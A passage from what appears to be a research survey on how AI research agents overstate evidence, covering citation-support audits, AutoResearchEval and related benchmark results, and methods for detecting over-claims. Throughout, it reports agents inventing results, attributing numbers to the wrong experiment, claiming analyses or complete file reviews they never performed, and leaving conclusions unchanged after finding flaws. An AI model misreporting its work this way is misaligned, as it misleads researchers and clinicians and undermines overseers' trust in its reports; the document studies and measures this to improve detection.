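### Partial support

Over-claims in this audit are most likely to be in the "partly supports" group. If an agent writes "X reduces deaths in hospital patients" and cites the invented trial of drug X, the paper covers the right drug and outcome, and its best estimate is a reduction in deaths. But the trial enrolled only patients over 65, and the interval around the estimate includes an increase in deaths. A judge with three labels would probably choose "partly supports", so this over-claim would not raise the wrong-paper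 rate.

The two judges also disagree most about whether a related paper establishes the whole sentence, which is the most important question for over-claiming. GLM-5.1 found that 46.7% of citations were to a related paper that didn't establish the whole sentence, while Opus 4.7 found 28.1%. That leaves about 37% of citations fully supported according to GLM-5.1 and about 61% according to Opus 4.7. Their rates for citations to the wrong paper differ by only about 5 percentage points.

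Jeong had 25 of the more substantial "partly supports" cases judged again with only two choices, yes or no. Ten became "no", because the paper was only loosely related, studied the wrong population or pointed in the wrong direction. Jeong estimates that counting such cases as failures could raise the overall failure rate to about 25%. Because the sample was only 25 cases, the true share that would become "no" could plausibly be from about a quarter to nearly 60%.

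Some of these citations are probably harmless. A sentence may make two points and cite a separate paper for each, so neither paper supports the whole sentence. The missing detail may also be in the full text, which the judges did not normally see. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found much more support when they searched whole guideline sections. The "partly supports" group therefore cannot be used to estimate over-claiming until someone records what each paper fails to support, such as the certainty, the population, the causal wording or the size of the effect.

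More recent models also cite sources that are on topic but don't support the claim, at least on questions outside biomedicine. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 130 general research questions and checked the web pages they cited. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 47.7% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 76.8%. The method is strict because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover.

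More searching made citations less likely to support the claims attached to them. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant more than 92% of the time. Longer research may lead a model to combine facts from several pages and cite only one of them, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

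### Citations in reference answers

Benchmark developers sometimes ask a language model to write the reference answers for grading other models. Jeong had a language model write such answers for 1,969 OpenBioRQ questions and audited about 360 of their citations. Nearly all the cited papers existed, but about 74% did not support the claims they were cited for. On a sample of 147, the failure rate was 73.5% with the main judge and 72.8% with Opus 4.7 as the judge.

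This rate is several times higher than the rate for the agents' own citations. A benchmark that rewarded models for citing the same papers as these reference answers would often penalise an agent for finding the right paper. Jeong therefore used the answers only as background for writing the checklists, not as a source of correct citations.

### Correct verdicts with poor evidence

An agent can also reach the right conclusion while citing a sentence that does not support it. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, recorded what small agents read and cited while judging SciFact claims. One claim was about how reactive oxygen species (chemically aggressive molecules) activate the protein FoxO3a when neurons die. Google's Gemma 3 4B correctly answered that the literature supports the claim, but in two runs it cited sentences that do not. One was about the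 same molecules and autophagy, the process by which cells recycle their own parts, and the other was about how these molecules help sense the size of microbes.

The software required the agent to read a document before citing a sentence from it, and the agent had done so. Both citations would therefore have passed a check on whether the agent had read its sources. They would also have passed a check on the final verdict.

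These results don't give an error rate. Yi and colleagues were studying faulty graphics processors that silently corrupt the scores a search tool uses to rank papers, and they chose cases in which the corruption had changed the search results. In another set of runs, without that selection, corrupted scores changed the cited sentences no more often than repeating a run did. But Gemma also cited an unsupportive sentence when the scores were correct, so this kind of mistake can happen without a hardware fault.

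Saqlain's experiment includes clearer cases of possible over-claiming. For 36 of the 100 claims, the correct answer was that there was not enough information. The two search agents gave that answer for only 12 and 15 of them, and declared the rest supported or contradicted. When Saqlain gave the same models the abstracts paired with the claims, they correctly withheld judgement on 28 and 31. The agents usually stopped after one or two searches, although they were allowed four. Some of their firm verdicts may have been justified, because the SciFact labels refer to particular abstracts and the agents could search all of PubMed.

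### What a citation check cannot see

A citation check covers only the papers an agent cites and the claims it cites them for. Many claims have no citation. On the main audit questions, DeepSeek-V4 cited sources in 38.5% of its answers and GLM-5.1 in 3.9%.

An agent can also cite accurately but selectively. In the MedEvidence case about early HIV treatment, only one of the two studies found a significantly higher risk of a dangerous reaction. An agent that cited only that study could describe it accurately and pass every check on the citation, yet leave the reader too certain of the risk. To detect this, a grader needs a list of the studies the agent should have considered.

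*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) measured this kind of coverage for a small agent answering from a collection of non-medical research papers. In one setup, the cited papers supported 58% of the agent's cited claims, but the agent found only 40% of the papers that human authors had cited for the same topic. Their choices are an imperfect standard, since people also favour some studies over others. Even so, reporting both figures makes it harder for an agent to look reliable by citing a few convenient papers.

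Checking whether a citation supports a claim can also miss a weak study that is cited accurately. An agent could correctly cite the Parkinson's study of methylphenidate for a significant drop in fatigue among patients on the drug, and a judge reading only the abstract would probably pass the sentence. If the agent then wrote that the drug reduces fatigue, the judge would have to check the comparison with placebo to see the problem. *When fluency outpaces provenance* therefore separates whether a source is adequate from whether it exists and whether it supports the claim. Its list of things to check includes study design, date, population and the authority of the institution.

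Cited sources can be of very poor quality. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 3,081 links that Microsoft Copilot gave in answers about dietary supplements and found that 72.7% were unverified sources. Blogs and other unregulated medical websites alone made up 61.4%. Even the "verified" category was lenient, since it included news, Wikipedia and supplement manufacturers' websites. A manufacturer's page may fully support the claim that a supplement improves sleep without providing good evidence that the claim is true.

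A retracted paper can also support a sentence word for word. Hammer's *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* treats such citations as a separate risk from invented or inaccurate ones. Software that checks whether a cited paper exists would pass a retracted one unless it also looked for a retraction notice. For papers still in good standing, a grader has to assess the study and then check whether the agent worded its conclusion to match the certainty of the evidence.

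## Do agents overstate the results of their own analyses?

When an agent downloads patient records, fits a model and reports that a drug lowers mortality, a grader has to compare the report with the data, code and logs from the run, because a citation check can't verify evidence the agent produced itself. The grader checks claims about the world, such as "the drug lowers mortality", and claims about the work done, such as "we adjusted for age and kidney function". If the code never adjusted for kidney function, the second claim is false even if the drug does lower mortality.

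Most of the evidence on both kinds comes from outside biomedicine. The broadest evaluation, AutoResearchEval, takes 39 of its 100 tasks from biology and medicine.

### Research with the answer withheld

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 tasks, each built from a published paper. The agent receives the paper's background and open question, but not its method or findings. In one task, the agent must find which features of the gut microbiome are associated with Parkinson's disease, and whether a diagnostic model built on one study's patients works on another's. Seventy tasks are open-ended, and the other 30 have a score to improve, such as the accuracy of predicting how well a guide RNA directs gene editing. The set excludes papers that relied entirely on laboratory experiments or on data that is not public.

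Eight systems attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs of up to four hours each. The instructions required the agent to commit to a hypothesis, state what result would refute it, run a real analysis and never make up a number. The agent then had to write a paper with a limitations section and reread it as a sceptical reviewer. A judging agent reviewed the code, data, logs and report from each run and sorted the faults it found into 45 types.

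### Over-claims and omitted limitations

The judge marked 625 of the 800 runs (78%) as "Overclaim", meaning that the agent exaggerated its findings while concealing negative results or failed attempts. It marked 498 runs (62%) as "Omit-Limits", meaning that the report left out a core limitation that invalidates the findings. Each run counts at most once under each label, however many exaggerations its report contains. Since the two counts add up to 1,123, at least 323 runs must have received both labels.

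Each system made 100 runs, so its figures in the table are also percentages.

| Model | Over-claim | Omitted limitation | Invented results | Flaw noted but not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86 | 60 | 3 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77 | 70 | 3 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72 | 52 | 29 | 87 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72 | 55 | 6 | 84 |
| MiniMax M3 | 81 | 63 | 19 | 84 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 80 | 62 | 36 | 92 |
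| GPT-5 mini | 69 | 57 | 6 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88 | 79 | 23 | 60 |
| All 800 runs | 625 | 498 | 125 | 660 |

The two Claude models rarely invented results, but they over-claimed about as often as the other systems. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest faults overall but the second most over-claims. With only one run per task, a gap as small as 77 versus 86 could be due to chance. The OpenAI and Google models tested were small, so their rates are a poor guide to those companies' strongest models.

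The over-claim label covers both exaggeration and concealment, and the count does not separate them. The limitation label applies only when the missing weakness invalidates the findings. Omitting a caveat that would only change "reduces" to "probably reduces" would not qualify, so the 62% leaves out many milder omissions that could still mislead a doctor.

The paper doesn't break down failures by scientific field, but its totals show that the share of biomedical runs with an established over-claim could be anywhere from 44% to 100%. The 39 biomedical tasks account for 312 of the 800 runs, and only 175 of the 800 had no established over-claim. Even if all 175 were biomedical, the other 137 biomedical runs (44%) would contain one. The developers classed 24 of the 39 tasks as biology and 15 as medicine, but these classes are rough, and a task on zinc transporters in cancer counts as chemistry.

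The judge's instructions may have inflated all these rates. Software normally rejected the judge's analysis if it listed fewer than 28 problems, or fewer than three in the writing, and the judge then had to find at least five more than before. The instructions set lower quotas for thin runs but did not exempt sound ones. The writing stage has only four fault types, including over-claims and omitted limitations, so a judge looking for a third problem would often report one of those two. A quota could also explain why a system with few coding faults has so many over-claims.

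As partial protection against this, the judge had to tie each problem to a specific file, log line or number, and a second pass separated established faults from those that the analysis raised but then qualified. The second group contains another 67 runs for over-claims and 143 for omitted limitations. Human experts largely agreed with the judge on a sample of 50 runs. But they used the same rubric, which could itself have biased the results, so the examples are better evidence than the percentages.

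### Simulated data and real conclusions

In 552 runs (69%), the judge found that the agent had tested its idea on data generated from its own assumptions or taken a similar shortcut. Simulations are a legitimate way to show what would follow if the assumptions were true, but claims about patients or cells need evidence from them.

One task on coronary artery disease required a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups. Gemini 3.5 Flash generated artificial patients who either had the disease or did not, with no follow-up time, so it could not have calculated a hazard ratio. It then named a metabolic index as the best predictor. But its own code had determined which index would rank first, and the indices differed so little in predictive accuracy that the difference could be noise.

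In another run, Gemini simulated free zinc inside healthy and cancerous cells. Its report gave the normal concentration as 10 to 100 picomolar, but its simulated healthy cells had only 0.46 picomolar. The simulated cancer cells had 294 to 602 picomolar, and the agent repeatedly claimed increases of 640 and 1,300 times. Relative to the normal range in the report, even the highest cancer concentration would be an increase of only 6 to 60 times. The agent divided correctly, and the concentrations it used were in its files, so only someone who compared the 0.46 picomolar baseline with the normal range would notice the error.

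Agents also mistook failures of their own programs for biological findings. DeepSeek V4 Pro rebuilt tauFisher, a method that estimates the body's internal time from gene activity, and tested it on artificial data. Its version predicted about 11.5 hours for every sample. The prediction was within two hours of the correct time in 16.7% of cases, the rate expected by chance, because a four-hour window covers a sixth of the day. The agent concluded that the original method exploits complex patterns in real gene activity, but its own version probably just did not work.

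Relative figures can hide poor results, just as "a 90% reduction" can make a small absolute benefit sound large. In another DeepSeek run, two programs for detecting objects in images scored 0.015 and 0.150 on a scale where a usable detector needs well over 0.5. The report described this as a 9.8-fold improvement and presented the relative comparison as the reliable finding, which would discourage readers from asking whether either program worked well.

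The instructions required a limitations section, but this did not prevent such errors. In a study of how small businesses adopt digital technology, GLM-5.2 listed five limitations but left out the two most important ones. Its ranking of barriers followed directly from weights it had chosen itself, and it had replaced the question about prediction error with a different one. A grader who only checked for a limitations section, or counted its entries, would have given this report full marks.

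### Flaws that the agent had already found

The most common fault, which the judge recorded in 660 runs (82.5%), was finding a serious flaw during the final review but leaving the conclusion unchanged. In one task on forecasting energy use in buildings, an agent reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. The neural network had barely learned anything. It explained less than 8% of the variation, while the agent had expected more than 60%. The agent called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its review, but still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

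The instructions may be partly responsible. They required the agent to append a review naming the weakest point in the argument, and to hedge its one-sentence conclusion if the evidence was weak, but they did not require it to revise the paper afterward. An agent could therefore follow most of the instructions closely and still produce an abstract that conflicts with the review.

A reader who stops at the abstract misses the caveat whether the agent never noticed the flaw or wrote it down but left it out of the abstract. The difference matters to a developer because an agent that has written down the flaw can produce a better abstract without getting better at spotting flaws.

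### Negative results stated too firmly

Over-claims are not always optimistic. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in language model credits, and computing time for experiments. The original human authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

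The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed hypotheses close to those of the human authors, then rejected them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The agents' final papers presented these negative results as substantive findings, although the experiments were too weak to support them. This is the same error as concluding from a trial with 54 deaths that drug X has no effect on mortality.

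Agents can also overstate negative results. A grader who checks only for exaggerated positive results may miss these claims, because an agent that abandons an attractive hypothesis can look honest. In drug discovery, an unsupported negative claim could do a different kind of harm from a false promise. If an agent tests a good drug target on a small dataset and reports that it does not matter for the disease, nobody may look at that target again.

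Kirgis and colleagues also had the agents send drafts to AI reviewers, who raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agents mostly added caveats and continued along the same lines. Adding a caveat can make a sentence match weak evidence without making that evidence stronger. The human reviewers judged that the conclusions in the finished papers still did not follow from the evidence.

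Two papers are too few to estimate a rate, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written the work. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

AutoResearchEval contains similar cases. MiniMax M3 tried to reproduce a method for guiding a robot's grip, but reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels and the training from 139 passes through the data to 12. Its robot never succeeded, whereas the published method had succeeded 82% to 91% of the time. The agent declared the hypothesis falsified "in its strong form", even though it had listed its own shortcuts as reasons for the gap. Its results showed only that a much smaller version of the method failed.

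### Numbers from the wrong experiment

A report may contain a precise result that no experiment supports. The agent may have invented the number or copied a real one from the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each happens by tracing individual numbers back to the agents' files.

In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent studies in the computational and physical sciences. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, audited the 135 papers for research integrity and passed only 21. A paper failed if it missed a single criterion. None of Claude Opus 4.8's 15 papers passed, although they met 65% of the criteria on average.

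GPT-6 Astra passed 11 of 15 audits, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4. The other six agents passed none. Astra judged its own papers, so its lead needs confirmation from another judge. That objection does not apply to Claude Opus 5.5, which did better than the three other Claude models tested.

The papers most often failed the criteria for whether the text matched the code and whether the numbers could be traced to recorded results. They almost never failed the criteria for overt cheating, such as typing the desired answer directly into the program.

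Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They labelled a number "traceable" if a result file gave that value for the quantity described in the text, "wrong source" if the files gave it only for a different experiment, metric or run, and "not found" if no available file supported it. A fourth label covered settings and other numbers that were not results. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were "wrong source". The "not found" numbers were not necessarily invented, since an agent may calculate a value and not save it.

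A similar error could occur in medicine. Suppose an agent analyses the trial of drug X, and the trial files record deaths at both 30 and 90 days. At 30 days, 4% of the drug group and 8% of the placebo group had died. If the agent reports these as the 90-day figures, it claims a 50% reduction in the risk of death when the actual 90-day reduction was 20%. A reader who searched the files for the 4% and 8% would still find them.

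A misattributed number is an error in the report but not always an over-claim, because it can make a result look worse than it was. To count over-claims, a grader would also have to record which way each mistake shifted the conclusion.

Searching the files for the value is a poor test. In the labelled sample, it accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote software that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to the same number in the result files:

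score = shared words / (√(distinct words in either place) × √(words around the claim))

If the sentence has four relevant words and the file label has three, and two of these are shared, there are five distinct words and the score is 2 / (√5 × √4), or about 0.45. The software requires a score of at least 0.12. It then repeats the search with up to ten nearby values that the paper does not report. For a reported value of 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The software certifies the reported value only if that value scores higher than all the others, because otherwise the match could be a coincidence.

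One paper reported 0.1000 as a result. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting and scored 0.11, so the software did not certify the number. A human annotator independently labelled it as coming from the wrong source.

The annotators judged 78 of the 85 numbers that the software certified (92%) to be traceable. The software certified only about a quarter of the results it examined. Most of the uncertified results were traceable too, so a lack of certification is a reason to check a number but not evidence that it is wrong.

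Even a perfectly traced number can support an over-claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case study called InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and reported the best result for each dataset, the same problem as with drug X's twenty subgroups. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, and correcting for it removed most of the claimed improvement.

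### Claims about the work done

A false statement about how an analysis was done can make a weak result look strong. For example, a scientist will trust a finding more after reading "we validated the model on an independent group of patients". In 577 of the 800 AutoResearchEval runs (72%), the code differed fundamentally from the method the agent said it would use. In 484 runs (60.5%), the judge found statements in the report that it could not trace to any code or log.

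One DeepSeek run compared two historical texts on heredity. Its report described a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 statements from the other, used as a check on the main analysis. The code contained no such catalogue, only about ten scores that the agent itself had assigned to each text. The report also said that the agent had coded both texts in full, although the pages the agent downloaded ended with a notice that the content had been cut off. An automated grader that read only the results gave the run a perfect score.

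*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* treats claims of work that was never done as more serious than exaggerated findings. This ranking makes sense for a reader who sees only the report, because they can often spot an exaggerated conclusion from the numbers given with it but can't tell that a check was never run.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* examines in detail whether agents falsely claim to have read everything they were asked to read. None of its five tasks is biomedical. Agents had to plan a software team's work from its backlog, check a set of mathematical proofs, or review code for security, infrastructure or release problems. The files were short enough to fit in every model's context window, and the prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review.

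Across twelve models, the agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. An LLM judge checked each agent's statements about what it had read against the record of its reading. The researchers also planted one to four defects in each task's files to test whether incomplete reading mattered.

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
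| Files unread, and the agent said so | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Files unread, and the agent did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Files unread, but the agent claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

In 80.4% of the runs in which the agent did not open every file, it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. The rate ranged by model from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Of all 1,140 runs, including those in which the agent opened every file, 54.6% were misleading in one of these two ways.

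When an agent leaves files unread, claiming a complete review is a wrong claim, because the log contradicts it, and not mentioning the unread files is a missing caveat. When Claude Opus 5 left files unread, it always either admitted this or falsely claimed to have read everything. In 100 runs, Grok 4.6 left out the caveat 54 times and falsely claimed a complete review only 8 times. A test that counted only false claims would have made Grok appear far more reliable than it was.

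The agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the largest share of the defects. Part of the reason may be that admissions were more common in the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. But users of these agents knew that someone still had to check the remaining files. Claiming a complete review does not itself cause an agent to miss defects, but it keeps users from learning that the agent left relevant lines unread, which does cause misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not.

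The same failure could undermine an evidence synthesis. Suppose a researcher gives an agent 40 trial reports on a drug, and the agent opens only 25 but writes that all 40 trials found no serious harms. Everything it says about the 25 may be correct, but if one of the other 15 reported liver failure, the conclusion is wrong, and a citation check would not reveal the error.

Dividing the reading among several agents increased coverage but did not make them report more honestly. A separate experiment with six models and 1,200 runs either required or prohibited subagents. Agents required to use them more often opened every file, but between 83% and 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. Biomedical systems such as BioResearcher also divide work among subagents, and a coordinating agent that does not check what they read can pass on a false account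 of it.

The 67.9% figure applies to demanding tasks. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and made the collections larger and more complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. However, the criterion for reading a file was lenient. A file counted as read if the agent had read a single line, which in a trial report could be the title. Among the runs that counted as complete, 17.8% had covered less than half of the lines.

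## How is an over-claim detected?

The doctors who checked AI-written conclusions for Jung and colleagues took about six minutes per fact. GPT-5.1's conclusions averaged 53 facts, so checking one at that rate would take a doctor more than five hours. Researchers therefore leave most of the checking to software, usually an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output). Detection methods differ mainly in what they compare a claim with, and each misses some forms of over-claim.

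### Splitting a text into facts

A conclusion can be partly right, so SciConBench's software splits it into atomic facts and labels each one. Suppose a user asks whether drug X reduces deaths, and an agent replies: "Investigators gave 400 inpatients over 65 either drug X or a placebo and followed them for 90 days. The drug may shorten hospital stays and reduce deaths, although the trial was small." The table shows this procedure applied to the reply's second sentence.

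| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Separate the sentences | "The drug may shorten hospital stays and reduce deaths, although the trial was small." |
| 2. Split into atomic facts | (a) The drug may shorten hospital stays. (b) The drug may reduce deaths. (c) The trial was small. |
| 3. Restore context | "The drug" becomes "drug X", and "the trial" becomes "the trial of drug X". |
| 4. Complete partial facts | (b) becomes "In inpatients over 65, drug X may reduce deaths within 90 days compared with placebo." |
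| 5. Remove irrelevant facts | (a) goes, because the question was about deaths. (c) stays as necessary context. |
| 6. Remove repeated facts | There are none. |
| 7. Find the evidence | The trial report, or a systematic review that includes the trial |
| 8. Label each fact | (b) and (c) are both supported. |

Jung and colleagues use a large model for steps 2 and 3, where a mistake would undermine every later step, and a smaller model for steps 4 to 6. This cuts the cost of processing a Cochrane conclusion from $0.35 to $0.13.

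The word "may" is most likely to be lost in step 2. It applies to both verbs but stands next to only the first, so a careless split produces "The drug may shorten hospital stays" and "The drug reduces deaths". The trial does not support the second statement, so the judge would penalize a careful agent for an over-claim it never made. "May" can also be lost in step 4, when a model rewrites the whole fact to add the population and the comparison.

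Dropping a "may" can also hide an over-claim. To measure recall, the software splits the reviewers' conclusion as well. If it turns their "may reduce deaths" into "reduces deaths", an agent that wrote that X reduces deaths gets full credit for that point. If the relevance filter removes the reviewers' remark that the trial was small, the agent isn't penalized for omitting it.

Splitting can also remove the link between two facts. "Patients on X lived longer because the drug reduces inflammation" may become "Patients on X lived longer" and "X reduces inflammation". A trial could support both without showing that one caused the other, and the judge never sees the unsupported "because". The method works best on claims that are wrong in themselves, such as a reversed effect or an invented number, and poorly on accurate facts that together leave a false impression.

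### Finding the evidence

SciConBench needs no search in step 7 because each question comes with a Cochrane review. Most questions people ask a research agent have no such review, so the detector has to search for evidence and may find the wrong evidence.

Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested this on 1,752 health claims from five collections. Two, PubMedQA and SciFact, are close to the research literature. The largest, PUBHEALTH, covers broader public-health claims and supplies more than half of the total. Each system had to label a claim as supported, contradicted or unaddressed (the evidence does not settle it either way). A system that treats any abstract on the same topic as support will miss unaddressed claims, which include many over-claims.

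Deka and Singh compared small classifiers, which only choose a label, with language models. They gave each system the claim alone, the claim with abstracts from a PubMed search, or the claim with the collection's reference evidence. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Random guessing would score about 0.32.

| System | Claim alone | With PubMed abstracts | With reference evidence |
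|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical classifiers (mean of 9 runs) | 0.547 | 0.386 | 0.692 |
| Language models asked only for a label (mean of 3 runs) | 0.331 | 0.343 | 0.648 |

Both kinds of system did much better when given the right evidence, but the PubMed search rarely found it. Among claims whose original source paper was known, the search placed that paper in the first ten results only 22% of the time.

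To measure how much retrieval helps, Deka and Singh look at the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label:

Recovery = (probability with retrieved abstracts − probability with claim alone) / (probability with reference evidence − probability with claim alone)

If the probability is 0.40 from the claim alone, 0.80 with the reference evidence and 0.50 with the retrieved abstracts, retrieval recovers 0.25 of the possible benefit. If the abstracts lower the probability to 0.30, recovery is −0.25. Average recovery over claims where the reference evidence helps was negative for all three classifiers tested, from −0.11 to −0.20. For one of them, BioBERT, retrieval changed 28% of all predictions from right to wrong and 14% from wrong to right.

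Retrieval helped with claims that resemble research findings. The language models' score rose from 0.118 to 0.502 on PubMedQA and from 0.291 to 0.486 on SciFact, but fell from 0.257 to 0.224 on PUBHEALTH. Checking a public-health claim may require a guideline or a news report, but a PubMed search returns abstracts on related topics. These abstracts are easy to mistake for evidence because they look authoritative and use the same terms as the claim.

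The results do not divide neatly between research claims and public-health claims. On HealthFC, another collection of general health claims, retrieval made the classifiers perform worse but raised the language models' score from 0.335 to 0.471. HealthFC contributed only 73 test claims, so this difference may not hold in a larger test. Deka and Singh tested only one search method on one database, and a detector that also searched guidelines might do better.

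Some of the language models had to write an evidence passage along with the label. A Gemma model that Deka and Singh had trained further on similar claims scored highest, at 0.483. The best model without this training scored 0.450 without retrieval, and the best with retrieval scored 0.431. But the Gemma model was given only the claim during the test, so it wrote its evidence passage from what it had learned in training. A detector should not count such a passage as a source, because the claims in it also need to be checked.

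Checking a research agent is therefore safer when it begins with the papers the agent cited and the reviews that cover them. A new search is still needed to find studies the agent missed, but a person or judge should confirm that each result addresses the claim before using it.

### Comparing strength

An ordinary support check can pass an exaggerated sentence even when the cited paper is the right one. Suppose a paper reports that coffee drinkers had fewer strokes, and an agent writes that coffee prevents strokes. Both statements have the same exposure, outcome and direction of effect. A judge who can answer only yes or no may well say yes, because the paper supports everything in the sentence except the verb "prevents".

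To compare strength, a checker grades both statements and subtracts the paper's grade from the agent's. On a simple scale, 0 could mean no relationship, 1 an association, 2 a possible cause and 3 a definite cause. The paper's statement scores 1 and the agent's scores 3, so the agent has exaggerated by two levels. A negative difference would indicate over-hedging.

Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, trained a language model to detect exaggeration. They collected pairs of press releases and abstracts that experts had labelled in earlier studies of exaggeration. Because few such pairs exist, they used a training method that presents each classification as a sentence with a blank to fill in, which lets a model learn from few examples. Their version also learned from related fill-in-the-blank questions, and it outperformed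 both the original method and ordinary supervised training. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, describes the goal as detecting differences in the strength of causal claims. Such a detector would miss an over-claim in which an agent kept the verb but extended the finding from women over 60 to everyone.

Newer LLM judges can check several aspects of a claim's strength by answering a list of questions. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), the judge checks whether a summary omits words such as "may" or "suggests", adds words such as "proves", or presents a preliminary finding as an established fact. These specific questions direct the judge to small words that it can miss when asked a general question about support.

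Counting hedges is not enough to detect an over-claim. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, to grade abstracts from journals in many fields and found hedges in nearly all abstracts in most fields. The presence of a hedge is therefore weak evidence of how strong the main claim is. The model rated claims as weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences, but it may have been responding to the topic rather than the wording. A developer could test this by changing only the hedge in a sentence and checking whether the grade changes.

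AI models seem to judge whether a claim is supported better when they use a finer scale. *CalBrief* (2026), a pilot test with 96 takeaways from 16 sets of papers, asked models to grade how well the papers supported each takeaway. When models chose among four levels and the researchers then merged these into two, the results were as good as or better than when models chose between two from the start. In the same test, a system with an explicit procedure for calibrating strength consistently rated takeaways too cautiously, and the same models did better when simply asked for a grade. A developer who used that system's ratings to edit an agent's text would add too much hedging.

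All of these comparisons miss spin that an agent copies from its source, because the agent's claim is then as strong as the source's. *RIGOURATE* addresses this by comparing the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the paper's own results. One model finds the relevant passages, tables and figures in the body of the paper, and another scores the overstatement and gives a reason.

The training scores came from eight language models, which graded each claim from the paper alone and then again with each peer review. Seeing a review raised 51.0% of the scores and lowered 32.6%, but the average rise was 0.028. The reviews made the models slightly more critical without changing most of their judgements. All 872 papers were about machine learning, so a medical version would need new training data, including trials that failed to meet their primary outcome.

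### Conclusions that rest on several papers

A conclusion that combines several papers can pass a support check on every citation and still be too strong. In the MedEvidence case on early HIV treatment, for example, a model could accurately cite the one study that found a higher risk. A checker would catch the over-claim only if it also looked for evidence against the conclusion.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, built a detector that does this. They call a conclusion "smoothed" when the cited documents support part of it but the whole is stronger or broader than those documents allow. Their method, SmoothScore, works in five steps:

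1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, keeping their hedges and limits.
2. For each conclusion, a support agent searches every cited document for evidence in its favour. A skeptic agent searches the same documents for contrary results, conditions and limitations.
3. A model identifies the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as performance or cost.
4. A model sorts the evidence under these aspects, so that findings for and against the same point stand side by side.
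5. A judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means that the wording is materially misleading.

In one example, a report favoured one way of building image generators over the method behind Stable Diffusion. A paper on Emu3, a model of the favoured type, reported that people preferred Emu3's images to those of a Stable Diffusion model, but a table in the same paper gave Emu3 a lower score on an automatic test. A checker looking only for support would have stopped at the first result and missed the lower score.

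On ResearcherBench, a set of questions about frontier research, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These figures don't apply directly to medicine because none of the four benchmarks Singha Roy and colleagues used is specifically biomedical.

SmoothScore also found conclusions about combinations that nobody had tested. One report claimed that three techniques would jointly keep an AI model fast, although the evidence covered each technique separately. A medical equivalent would be claiming that two drugs work well together because each works alone. A check that splits such a claim into separate facts could miss the problem by marking each fact as supported.

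The skeptic agent reads only the documents that the report cites, so SmoothScore cannot tell when an agent has left out unfavourable studies.

### Scanning for suspicious phrases

A rule scanner, such as the one Lin and Yeh describe in meta-pipe, takes less work to run because it only looks for listed patterns in the text. Some of its rules, such as the one that flags "best" or "most effective" without a citation, need little more than a word list.

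Other rules depend on facts about the studies. "Led to" and "resulted in" are suspicious only if the data came from a study without random assignment. Another rule flags firm statements when I², the percentage of variation between study results that goes beyond chance, is over 50%, such as "Treatment consistently improves" in an analysis with an I² of 72%. A word list alone can't apply that rule, but meta-pipe calculates I² at an earlier stage.

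This kind of scanner can easily miss an over-claim. "X saves lives" contains no superlative, no "clearly" and none of the listed causal verbs, yet it may be the strongest claim in the review. The scanner may also flag a sound sentence, such as an introduction's statement that smoking has caused many deaths. Lin and Yeh have not validated meta-pipe's scanner on real clinical reviews, so the frequency of either error is unknown.

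The pipeline requires a person to approve several earlier decisions, including the GRADE ratings, but its table of stages lists no human decision at the stage where the scan runs. Until someone tests the scanner, its output is best used as a list of sentences for an editor to reread. A review with no matches may still contain over-claims.

### Reading the code and data

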